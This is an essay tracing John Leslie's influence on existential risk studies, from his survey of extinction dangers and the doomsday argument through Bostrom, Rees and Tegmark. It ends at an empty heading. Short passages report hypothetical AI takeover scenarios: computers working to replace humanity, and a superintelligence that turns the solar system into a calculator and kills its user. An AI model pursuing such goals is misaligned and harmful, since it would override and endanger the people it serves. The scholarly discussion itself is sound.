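# John Leslie's influence on existential risk studies

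## 1989 to 1996: what Leslie argued in "The End of the World"

John Leslie (born 1940) is a Canadian philosopher and professor emeritus at the University of Guelph. Most of his books deal with cosmology and value, and he would most like to be remembered for the idea that the universe could exist because of its goodness. In 1996 he published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, a 310-page study of how humanity might die out, how likely that is and why it would matter. Six years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on the book in the paper that introduced the term "existential risk", meaning a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most accounts date the field of existential risk studies from Bostrom's paper, and later writers name Leslie as a forerunner.

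*The End of the World* starts with two chapters on the dangers and one on how to judge them. Next come a chapter called "Why Prolong Human History?" and two on the doomsday argument, which infers a higher chance of early extinction from our early place in the order of human births. The last chapter covers the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. Leslie uses the survey of dangers to make a first estimate of the risk, raises that estimate with the doomsday argument, and draws on ethics to explain why anyone should try to reduce the risk.

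### The survey of dangers

The publisher of Leslie's book advertised it as "the first comprehensive survey" of potential catastrophes. Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford electrical engineer, listed them all in a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie considered seven well recognised: nuclear, biological and chemical war, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. He thought people often overlooked the rest. The natural disasters he listed included volcanic eruptions, asteroids and comets, a nearby supernova, and an extreme ice age caused by passage through an interstellar cloud. The man-made ones include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, a new big bang in a laboratory, annihilation by extraterrestrials, and unwillingness to rear children. The natural and man-made lists both end with "something-we-know-not-what".

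A month before the book appeared, Leslie (1996) summarised the dangers for newspaper readers in *The end is nigh*. He argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union had left its nuclear bombs in place and might even have raised the danger of accidental war. Gene splicing could produce essentially new diseases for use as aerosols, and a vaccine the aggressor relied on might fail. He compared the threat from natural disease to myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. He also feared runaway climate change, in which warming releases methane from land and continental shelves, and the methane, about thirty times as powerful a warmer as carbon dioxide molecule for molecule, causes more warming. He thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had set aside worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that could sway politicians.

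Most of these threats would be terrible without killing everyone, and the hard part of any such survey is showing how a catastrophe could lead to extinction. Leslie knew the objection that people in remote regions would survive the poisoning of the industrial world. According to Bracewell, he replied that some effects of pollution are global. He worried in particular about ozone loss, because sunscreen can't protect the world's plants and animals, and about the oceanic phytoplankton on which much other life depends.

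Leslie treated the physics experiments, the strangest part of his list, with some care. In one scenario, a particle accelerator makes a small lump of quark matter, which converts everything it touches into more of itself until it has consumed the Earth. Physicists usually replied that cosmic rays strike the atmosphere all the time, so if this could happen, it would have happened already. Leslie answered that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, and that these could decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. In the other scenario, space is filled with a field that resembles a ball trapped in a hollow. A violent enough collision could knock it out, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Leslie granted that no experiment had come near the required energies, but some physicists expected to reach them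 within two centuries. John Reilly, a lawyer who reviewed the book at length in *The Long View* (1998), thought this danger plainly imaginary and complained that Leslie had piled up his scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility".

Leslie expected "grey goo", a runaway of tiny self-copying machines, to be two or three centuries off, and wrote that full-sized computers rather than miniature ones "pose the main threat in the near future". In his view, they controlled nuclear weapons to an extent the public did not know, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith, 1998) reports correspondence in which he supported this with press forecasts that 45,000 mainframes would crash at the turn of the millennium.

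Leslie's more lasting worry was that computers would replace humans. He wrote that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them suggested that it might then be a good thing if computers replaced all of us, since the machines could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that "The computers might soon be working towards it themselves". The danger he described came mainly from human choices, because some people would want the replacement and bad philosophy would make it look harmless. He thought it far from clear that a computer, however clever, would ever be conscious and so have a life worth living. If computers could not be conscious, replacing humans with them would leave nobody whose life could go well.

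Philosophy has its own heading in the catalogue. Bracewell lists threats associated with religions, Schopenhauer's pessimism, the prisoner's dilemma and negative utilitarianism, the view that only the reduction of suffering counts. Leslie mainly objected to colleagues who regarded ethics as merely a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people happen to exist. On this view, people who never exist have no claim on anyone, so if the loss of the ozone layer prevented all future generations, it would wrong none of them. He called these doctrines yet another threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

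### The doomsday argument

The argument that takes up so much of the book predates Leslie's work on it. In 1974 the cosmologist Brandon Carter stated the anthropic principle, that what we can expect to observe is limited by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers. Around 1980, according to Lubbock's *The Odds on Doomsday*, Carter applied the same kind of thinking to the human species and asked where in its history a person should expect to be. He lectured on the idea but did not publish it. Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, reconstructed the reasoning and published it in 1989. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), credits Leslie with the first clear published statement.

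The 1989 publications were modest. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) cites an article in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society and a page of Leslie's book *Universes*. Over a dozen papers followed. According to Leslie, Tipler named the argument, and Carter objected to the word "doom".

The argument starts from population growth, which has been so fast that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity died out in the next century, we would have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it went on to colonise the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million of all humans would have lived when we did. In a 1990 paper, which Bostrom quotes, Leslie wrote that unless we have some reason to believe otherwise, we should take our own place in history to be "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Under this rule, we should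 think extinction in the next century more likely than we did before considering our place in history.

Leslie used lotteries and urns to turn this into a calculation. Mark Greenberg, a critic of the argument, gives a simple version in *Apocalypse not just now*, published in the London Review of Books. An urn holds either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1, and you draw ball number 3 at random. The chance of drawing that ball is one in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and one in 100 if it holds 100, so the draw favours the smaller number by a factor of ten. If the two were equally likely before the draw, the probability that the urn holds 10 balls is now about 91 percent.

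The starting odds matter too. In an example Reilly gives, you think a lottery is 98 percent likely to have 1,000 entrants and 2 percent likely to have 10. Your name is then among the first three drawn. The chance of this is 30 percent with 10 entrants and 0.3 percent with 1,000, so the probability that the lottery has 10 entrants rises from 2 percent to 67 percent.

In the human case, the number on the ball is your birth rank, your position in the order of all humans ever born, which is about 60 billion for people alive today. Suppose humanity will end after either 100 billion births or 100 trillion. Suppose also that a study of the actual dangers leads you to give the first possibility a prior probability of 5 percent, where "prior" means before you take your birth rank into account. To apply Bayes's rule, you multiply each prior by the chance of having your birth rank if that hypothesis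 is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

| Total humans ever born | Prior probability | Chance of having rank 60 billion | Prior × chance | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5% | 1 in 100 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 98% |
| 100 trillion | 95% | 1 in 100 trillion | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2% |

The given birth rank is 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total, which changes the odds of early extinction from 1:19 to 1,000:19. Bostrom gets the same result with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, because only the ratio of the totals matters. Kopf and colleagues generalise the calculation by dividing the prior probability of every total N at least as large as one's own rank by N, then rescaling, which penalises longer futures in proportion to their total population. A lower prior for the smaller total gives a lower posterior, but the probability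 still shifts upward. A prior of 0.1 percent, for example, rises to about 50 percent.

Leslie's doomsday argument belongs in the same book as his survey of dangers because it needs a prior. In his own doomsday argument, published in 1993, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated humanity's future from the length of its past alone. Leslie insisted that the ordinary evidence about bombs, germs and ozone comes first, because it supplies the prior probabilities that the argument then adjusts. Bostrom thought that the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but he considered Leslie's version a great improvement on Gott's. The weak point in both versions is the assumption that a person's birth rank can be treated as a random draw.

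Leslie spent much of the book answering objections. One was that an ancient Roman could have reasoned in the same way and wrongly expected humanity to end soon. According to Reilly, Leslie accepted that the Roman's reasoning would have been sound. The Roman happened to live early, and a method that leads most people to the right conclusion can still mislead a few.

Another difficulty was deciding whether altered descendants or thinking machines belong in the argument's reference class, the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as randomly drawn. Leslie replied in the book that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". In his view, anyone interested in the future of two-armed humans with our sort of intelligence could count only those, and others could include descendants with three arms or godlike minds. He added that the argument gives a warning even about the next few centuries alone,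 when he presumed there would be little chance of transferring human thought to machines in a way that led people to call the machines human. Bostrom pointed out that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie knew of such forecasts and had reported similar ones in his own article, but he doubted that a clever machine would be one of us.

Leslie also stressed that the argument shifts probabilities and does not predict what will happen. Someone who starts out very confident of a long future may remain fairly confident. Precautions can still improve the odds, because they change the dangers on which the prior probability is based. According to Bostrom, Leslie hoped that people who accepted the argument would be more willing to take precautions such as nuclear disarmament, watching for incoming meteors, and taking care with high-energy experiments.

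### Why extinction would be a loss

A higher estimate of the risk of extinction is a reason to act only if extinction would be bad, and Leslie found that much of the moral philosophy of his time offered no reason to think it would be. Reilly, who gives the fullest account of this part of the book, thought it "by far the most valuable and readable". Leslie's chief target was John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) bases political morality on fairness, which concerns how we treat people who exist. In Leslie's reading, fairness creates no particular duty to raise overall well-being. Nor does it imply that a large population is better than a small one, or even better than none, since nobody is treated unfairly if nobody exists.

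He was equally opposed to ethicists who argue that it would be better to have no human population at all, since any population will include some unhappy people. Reilly describes Leslie's position as a form of utilitarianism that treats values as objective. On this view, lives worth living are good and a world with them is better than one without them, so people now alive have a duty to keep human history going, even though no particular future person has a right to be born. This fits the rest of his philosophy, in which a universe's goodness could be the reason it exists. Reilly saw a connection between whether we should bring about future societies that are less than blissful and how a good God could have made an imperfect world.

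Leslie thought the duty might affect very different decisions. A government under nuclear attack would have to decide whether to strike back when doing so could wipe out humanity. Cutting greenhouse gases would mean paying now for a much later benefit. Even birth rates could matter. He calculated that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon*, sympathised with the main thrust of the book but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. He also objected that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for an awkward result in population ethics. If extra lives worth living always make the world better, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. The objection is fair against anyone who argues from the value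 of additional lives, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that Leslie most needed, that a future with people is better than one without them.

### The estimate of 70 percent

Leslie's estimate is surprisingly optimistic, given the many dangers he describes and the doomsday argument, which raises the estimated risk. In the book, he was inclined to call humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". He told Smith in correspondence that he had put the risk at 5 percent before applying the argument and 30 percent after. In his February 1996 article, he also started at 5 percent, which he called a "guesstimate", but the argument raised his estimate to 40 percent.

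Moving from 5 percent to 30 multiplies the odds by about 8, whereas the worked example multiplied them by 1,000. Leslie told Smith that he had stopped at 30 because he believed the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. The number of balls in an urn is settled before anyone draws. If the world is deterministic, the total number of humans is settled in the same way, and one's birth rank can be evidence about it. If future chance events will decide how long humanity lasts, there is not yet a fixed total for the rank to be evidence about, and the analogy becomes much weaker. Leslie thought indeterminism weakened the argument without destroying it. Bostrom did not accept that it made a serious difference.

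Leslie did not use a formula to get from that belief to the figure of 30 percent, and Bracewell was impatient that, after so much talk of risk assessment, Leslie offered what he felt "inclined to say". Leslie had also declined to combine the separate dangers mathematically, because the total risk cannot exceed 100 percent. Bracewell answered that actuaries combine such risks routinely. He was right about the method. Ten independent dangers of 3 percent each give a total risk of about 26 percent, and adding more could never push the total past 100 percent. But the inputs would still have been guesses, and Leslie presented his figure as a considered opinion rather than a measurement.

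Leslie thought the danger was greatest early in the five centuries. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes him as calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger". If humanity survived that period, Leslie thought it would have an excellent chance of lasting for very many more millennia.

He kept to most of this in later papers. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) gives nearly the same list of threats, including the complete replacement of humans by computers, "as some people think would be desirable", and the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence. In that paper he weakened the doomsday argument to allow for a world that is probably indeterministic, and concluded that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. He used indeterminism again in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie,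 2008) to explain how someone who hopes for an endless afterlife could accept an argument against believing that we are extremely early.

In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) turned to the question of whether humans will spread across the galaxy. He thought they would probably begin to if they survived a little longer. He conceded that philosophers disagree about how to apply Carter's principle, but held it safe to conclude that the chances of galactic colonisation "cannot be high". He wrote that we should still work to make them as high as possible, and resist the philosophers who argue that human extinction would be no tragedy.

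## 1999 to 2003: Bostrom and Rees keep the dangers and doubt the argument

Nick Bostrom defended the doomsday argument before he surveyed the ways humanity might end. Korb and Oliver had attacked it in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Bostrom replied in 1999 with *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, where he sorted their remarks into five objections and argued that all five failed. He concluded only that someone still had to find out what, if anything, was wrong with the argument. By 2002, when his paper on existential risks appeared, he thought he knew what was wrong with it. He gave it a single paragraph in that paper and made much more use of Leslie's survey of dangers.

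### What Bostrom took from Leslie

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, cited *The End of the World* six times and thanked Leslie for comments. The broadest citation, in a footnote to his list of ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, refers readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" for more detail on some of them. He also took facts from the book, including that the world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times the amount in warheads, and that the Earth had been through at least five mass extinctions and perhaps more than a dozen. On the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, he cited Leslie's second chapter alongside an estimate attributed to President Kennedy, "somewhere between one out of three and even".

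Bostrom wrote little about why extinction would be bad. He noted his assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing, and added that collective suicide would be no disaster if Schopenhauer's pessimism were correct. He referred readers to Leslie's chapter 4, "Why Prolong Human History?", for more on the ethics. Bostrom's paper mentions John Rawls, Leslie's chief opponent on this question, only in a footnote about the word "maximin".

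Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions has eleven entries, in rough order of probability. Like Leslie's catalogue, it includes nuclear war, engineered and natural disease, nanotechnology, asteroids, physics experiments, runaway warming and a final category for unforeseen dangers. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top and runaway warming at the bottom, and added the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down. He left out supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and falling fertility as too unlikely to cause human extinction. He used the thinning of the ozone layer, which had worried Leslie greatly, as his example of a global harm that people could endure.

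Bostrom did not cite Leslie on computers. In his passage on badly programmed superintelligence, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and his own earlier work. For further analysis he recommended *Friendly AI* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Bostrom also described a different danger from Leslie's, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Leslie had mainly feared that people would choose to hand the world over to machines that might not be conscious. Bostrom came closest to this in an appendix, where he suggested, again without citing Leslie, that competition among machines and uploaded minds might favour activities that involve no consciousness.

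### A broader kind of disaster

Leslie had asked whether humans would die out. Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal. By "terminal" he meant that it would either kill its victims or cripple them permanently. His largest addition to Leslie was to count a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster, alongside extinction. Under his definition, a world government that ended technological progress for ever would be an existential disaster even if nobody died and everyone was comfortable.

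Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The classes depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a sudden accident or act of destruction | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, misuse of nanotechnology |
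| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Lack of resources after a collapse, a stagnant world government |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and undesirable form | One uploaded mind takes over, a superintelligence pursues faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Evolution that erodes our values, destruction by extraterrestrials |

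All six citations of Leslie's book concern extinction, and nearly everything in his catalogue would be a bang. The other three classes raise a difficulty that Leslie mostly avoided. The meaning of human extinction is fairly clear, but nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding which futures are desirable. Bostrom admitted this, and also noticed that if a desirable future has to include most people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster, because most of them would be dead by then. He left that problem unsolved.

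Under the wider definition, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be a crunch. Bostrom therefore concluded that humanity had no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, even though technology created the greatest dangers. Rather than stopping research in general, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

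Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks as a separate subject. Humanity cannot learn from its mistakes if the first one is fatal, and institutions developed for smaller disasters may be of little use. Reducing these risks benefits everyone, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. The harm is also enormously greater if one counts the welfare of future generations. Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, so maximin implies that we should assume extinction is coming and enjoy ourselves. Maxipok turns Leslie's view that people now alive should keep human history going into a practical rule, though Bostrom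 did not claim that it overrides every other moral aim.

### Why the doomsday argument lost its central place

Leslie first estimated the risk from the dangers themselves, then raised his estimate using the doomsday argument. Bostrom kept this two-part method, in which one can estimate the risk directly, by assigning a probability to each kind of disaster, or indirectly, by reasoning from general features of our situation. Leslie's indirect reasoning relied almost entirely on the doomsday argument, while Bostrom considered several other indirect arguments. One began from the absence of any sign of extraterrestrials. On this argument, some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable, and if our ancestors did not already pass it, it lies ahead of us. Another was his own simulation argument, and he thought that psychological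 biases might matter too.

Bostrom thought it "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. His figure isn't directly comparable to Leslie's 30 percent, which was for extinction within five centuries, because Bostrom set no time limit and included crunches, shrieks and whimpers. More important, Bostrom reached his figure without relying on the doomsday argument, which Leslie had needed to get from 5 percent to 30. Bostrom added that even a risk of about 1 percent would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake. If that is right, people can work on the dangers without first settling a dispute about probability theory.

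Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that our actual situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. He gave his reasons in the book *Anthropic Bias*, published the same year. In the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, he replaced Leslie's advice to think of one's position as "fairly typical" with a more exact rule, the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in your reference class. A doomsday reasoner can then say that the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of humans.

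The rule is easy to justify for an urn, because you can draw a ball and ask how likely each number is before you look. Nobody has ever been in that position with their own birth rank. Bostrom tried to invent a suitable case, in which you don't know whether humans are alone or one of a million similar species, and so don't know your rank among all intelligent beings. But you would still know that you were roughly the 60 billionth human, so you could consistently refuse to treat your place within the human species as random. Bostrom called this a "loose end" that opponents of the argument could use.

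The choice of reference class caused more trouble. Leslie thought people could define it according to what they wanted to know. Someone who wants to know how many red balls are in an urn can decide where red shades into orange, and the calculation works wherever they draw the line. Bostrom asked what would happen if you chose the class of everyone born on the same day as you or later. You would be among its earliest members whenever you lived, and would have to expect extinction almost at once. Leslie, using an idea he credited to Carter, replied that the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so small that no alarming conclusion follows.

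Bostrom showed that adjusting the prior doesn't work in general. Suppose you think there is a 25 percent chance that humanity will end before 2100, and that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humans do. You could take as your reference class all humans, or only the people who know about Crick and Watson. As an illustration, suppose a later end would mean ten times as many humans in total, but a hundred times as many people who know about Crick and Watson. Using the class of all humans raises the probability of an end before 2100 from 25 percent to 77 percent, while using the smaller class raises it to 97 percent. Both calculations start from the same prior for the same event, so adjusting the prior cannot make both answers correct.

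A reference class that includes rocks is too wide, and one that excludes everybody born before you is too narrow, but Bostrom found no rule for choosing among the classes in between. He came to think that the choice is partly subjective, and that the same person can legitimately use different classes at different times. So someone who chooses a class that doesn't support the doomsday argument isn't necessarily making a mistake.

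Bostrom also pointed out that the total number of humans could be small without humanity dying out. The population might shrink and last for a very long time, or people might turn into posthumans, who belong to another reference class. Bostrom hoped for posthumanity, so even if the doomsday argument were sound, he might have concluded only that posthumanity would arrive fairly soon.

### Random births and the chance of existing

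In his 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Mark Greenberg attacked the comparison with an urn more directly. He argued that drawing ball number 3 favours the smaller urn only if all the balls in the urn are equally likely to be drawn and the smaller urn is certain to contain ball 3. If the smaller urn could hold any ten of the hundred balls, drawing number 3 would not help you work out which urn you had.

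Greenberg thought that no one could both have a random birth rank and be certain to exist however long humanity lasted. If you could equally well have had any birth rank in a history of trillions of people, you might not have existed in a shorter history. If you were certain to be among the first 100 billion people however long humanity lasted, your birth rank was not random. In a public exchange with Greenberg, Leslie answered that we need only consider the actual course of history, in which you definitely exist, and that a vast future population would still make you "exceptionally early". He also found it unintuitive that a person's chance of being born should rise with the number of humans. Greenberg replied that this follows from the randomness Leslie's argument needed.

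Others turned the same thought into a calculation, using what Bostrom named the self-indication assumption, the rule that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In notes to his *Preprint archive*, Bostrom wrote that the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks was probably the first to suggest it, but that Dieks's original paper did not show that it exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift in probability. The cosmologist Ken Olum set out the full calculation and defended it at length. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, first multiplies each prior by the total number of observers, because a larger population gives you more chances to exist, and only then takes birth rank into account.

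Applied to the earlier example, in which humanity ends after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births, this gives:

| Total humans ever born | Prior probability | Prior × number of humans | After multiplying by the chance of rank 60 billion | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5% | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 trillion | 95% | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 0.95 | 95% |

Your existence lowers the probability of the shorter history to about 1 in 19,000. Your birth rank is then 1,000 times more likely under the shorter history, which brings the probability back to exactly 5 percent. The two effects cancel for any priors and any two totals larger than your birth rank. On this view, Leslie should have kept his original estimate of 5 percent.

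Olum asked readers to imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start with even odds and conclude that heads was about 99 percent likely. Olum would start by thinking tails about 99 percent likely, because more people would exist to consider the question, and return to even odds after seeing the room number. He compared this with an experiment that draws its subjects at random from a large pool. Leslie's answer would be right only if you were guaranteed to be chosen however the coin landed, and the experimenters could not give everyone that guarantee. Olum suspected that this was also why Leslie thought indeterminism weakened the argument. If the result of the toss is not yet settled when the first ten rooms are filled, nobody can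 arrange your place in advance.

Leslie offered a counterexample to the self-indication assumption from astronomy. Suppose a theory predicts that planets with observers exist only in a special region of the galaxy, and astronomers later discover that the Sun is in that region. This ought to be excellent evidence for the theory. But under the self-indication assumption, a rival theory with planets everywhere starts out far more probable because it predicts so many more observers, and the discovery only makes the two theories equally probable. Olum agreed that this was counterintuitive and accepted it. Bostrom's example of the "presumptuous philosopher" makes the problem clearer. Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which predicts a universe a trillion times larger than the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe has a trillion times more observers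 and is therefore a trillion times more likely. Olum was willing to side with the philosopher, although he thought that theories with enormous numbers in them might deserve much lower priors.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a reply to Olum in 2003. In the same year, according to the *Preprint archive*, the philosopher Elliott Sober attacked both Gott's and Leslie's versions of the argument in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*. The critics disagreed about where the mistake was, and every solution seemed to have an unwelcome consequence. The same evidence about bombs and germs could give a 5 percent or a 98 percent risk of extinction, depending on whether the argument was right. Olum rejected the argument but still thought the present was dangerous, because people could destroy their species but lacked good safeguards. He thought humanity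 might last a very long time if it got through this period.

### Rees and "Our Final Hour"

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought these dangers to a general audience in *Our final hour* (Rees 2003). He had called the book *Our Final Century?*. In a talk reported in CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman*, he recalled that his British publisher removed the question mark and his American publisher changed "century" to "hour". The book has chapters on terrorism and scientific error, asteroid impacts, human damage to the Earth, and extreme risks, and Chapter 10 is titled "The Doomsday Philosophers".

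The book's best-known claim, which Tickell quotes in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, is that "our present civilisation" has at best an even chance of surviving the century. A civilisation could collapse and leave survivors, so this is not an estimate of human extinction, though many people have read it as one. It therefore can't be compared directly with Leslie's 30 percent, which is for extinction over five centuries.

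The doomsday argument seems to have played no part in this estimate. According to New York Press' review *Smile!* (2014), Rees gave the estimate early in the book, well before Carter's argument. He also explained his concern in terms of technology. In Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, he wrote that "our civilisation may be threatened by 21st-century technology" and that the present century seemed the most crucial in the Earth's history. That belief fits awkwardly with the premise of the doomsday argument as he presented it, that we should not assume we live at a special time.

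A blog post, *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), quotes long passages from chapter 10 of Rees's book, in which he credits the argument to Carter and does not mention Leslie. Rees had known Carter for decades and did not need Leslie's book to learn of the argument. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalled first presenting it about forty years earlier at a Cambridge meeting organised by Rees, his former classmate. Bostrom's footnotes show his debts to Leslie, but the evidence that Leslie influenced Rees is much weaker.

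Rees did not endorse the argument. It reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only a real intellectual could believe something so foolish. But he admitted that "pinpointing an explicit flaw is not a trivial exercise", and thought it worth trying, since nobody welcomes a new reason to think that humanity's days are numbered. The blogger claimed that one flaw is that nothing has yet settled how many people there will be, so our birth rank is not a random draw. Leslie had conceded part of this when he accepted that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic.

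Leslie had been reading Rees. In a 1998 article on cosmology for the London Review of Books, he borrowed Rees's comparison of the Earth's history to a walk halfway across America at one step every two thousand years. The following year, in his list of threats, he referred readers to a recent book by Rees, the Astronomer Royal, on the danger from very high-energy experiments.

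## 2004 to 2020: from "Global Catastrophic Risks" to "The Precipice"

Leslie and Rees had both worried that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, the physicist Robert Jaffe and colleagues wrote a safety report on three possible disasters. A collision might tip space into a lower-energy state, make a black hole that swallowed the planet, or create a "strangelet", the self-spreading lump of quark matter that Leslie had described. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that if any of these could happen, cosmic rays and other natural events would almost certainly cause it before the collider did. This is reassuring only if natural events rarely cause such disasters, and the usual evidence for that was the Earth's long survival.

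In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have not been destroyed. Even if the average region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would see no such event in their own past. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers.

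### A bound on planet-destroying catastrophes

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bostrom first looked for objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice it. No planet in our solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen distant planets pass in front of their stars, so those planets have not collapsed either, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence limits how often black holes or strangelets can destroy a planet, but not how often the state of space itself can change. Such a change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

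For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. If catastrophes strike any given place at random, once every τ years on average, a region stays intact for a time *t* with probability e^(−t/τ). They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time after the Big Bang, multiplied it by this probability and rescaled the result to get the formation dates that observers should expect their own planets to have.

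If catastrophes are frequent, almost all observers should live on planets that formed early. If τ is one billion years, for example, the survival factor is about 60 times as large for a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang as for one that formed at 9.1 billion years, when the Earth did. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that τ is long. Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 percent confidence. In round numbers, such catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, so the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year.

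In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied that the calculation contained a fundamental error. The survival factor covers the whole time from the Big Bang to the planet's formation, but most catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, can harm a planet only once it exists. If the danger starts at formation and stays constant, a late planet is as likely as an early one to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate of catastrophes.

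Kent was right that the method does not give a general bound, but his objection has less force for vacuum decay, the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the method. If such a change in the state of space had swept through before the Earth formed, the Earth as we know it would not exist, so it makes sense to count the earlier years for this danger.

Kent also doubted the factor of 1,000. Jaffe and colleagues had acknowledged that on sufficiently cautious assumptions their evidence supported only a factor of 10, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion per year. He did not accept that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small" either. Counting only the six billion people then alive, that risk amounts to an expected 0.006 deaths a year, but Kent also counted the lives of all future generations, and thought that accepting such a risk would be far out of line with established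 policy on radiation. Leslie had likewise argued that extinction is bad in large part because of the loss of future people.

The central idea of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, the selection effect, was Carter's, and they cited his 1974 paper and Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* for it. Leslie contributed mainly on other dangers. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered germs or nanotechnology, so "we still have plenty to worry about", and they referred readers to Leslie's *The End of the World* and to Bostrom, Rees and the American judge Richard Posner on these dangers. They also thanked Leslie for comments on the paper.

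The calculation resembles the doomsday argument, since both treat our position in time as if it were a random draw from the positions observers occupy. Leslie had done much more to develop that argument.

### "Global Catastrophic Risks"

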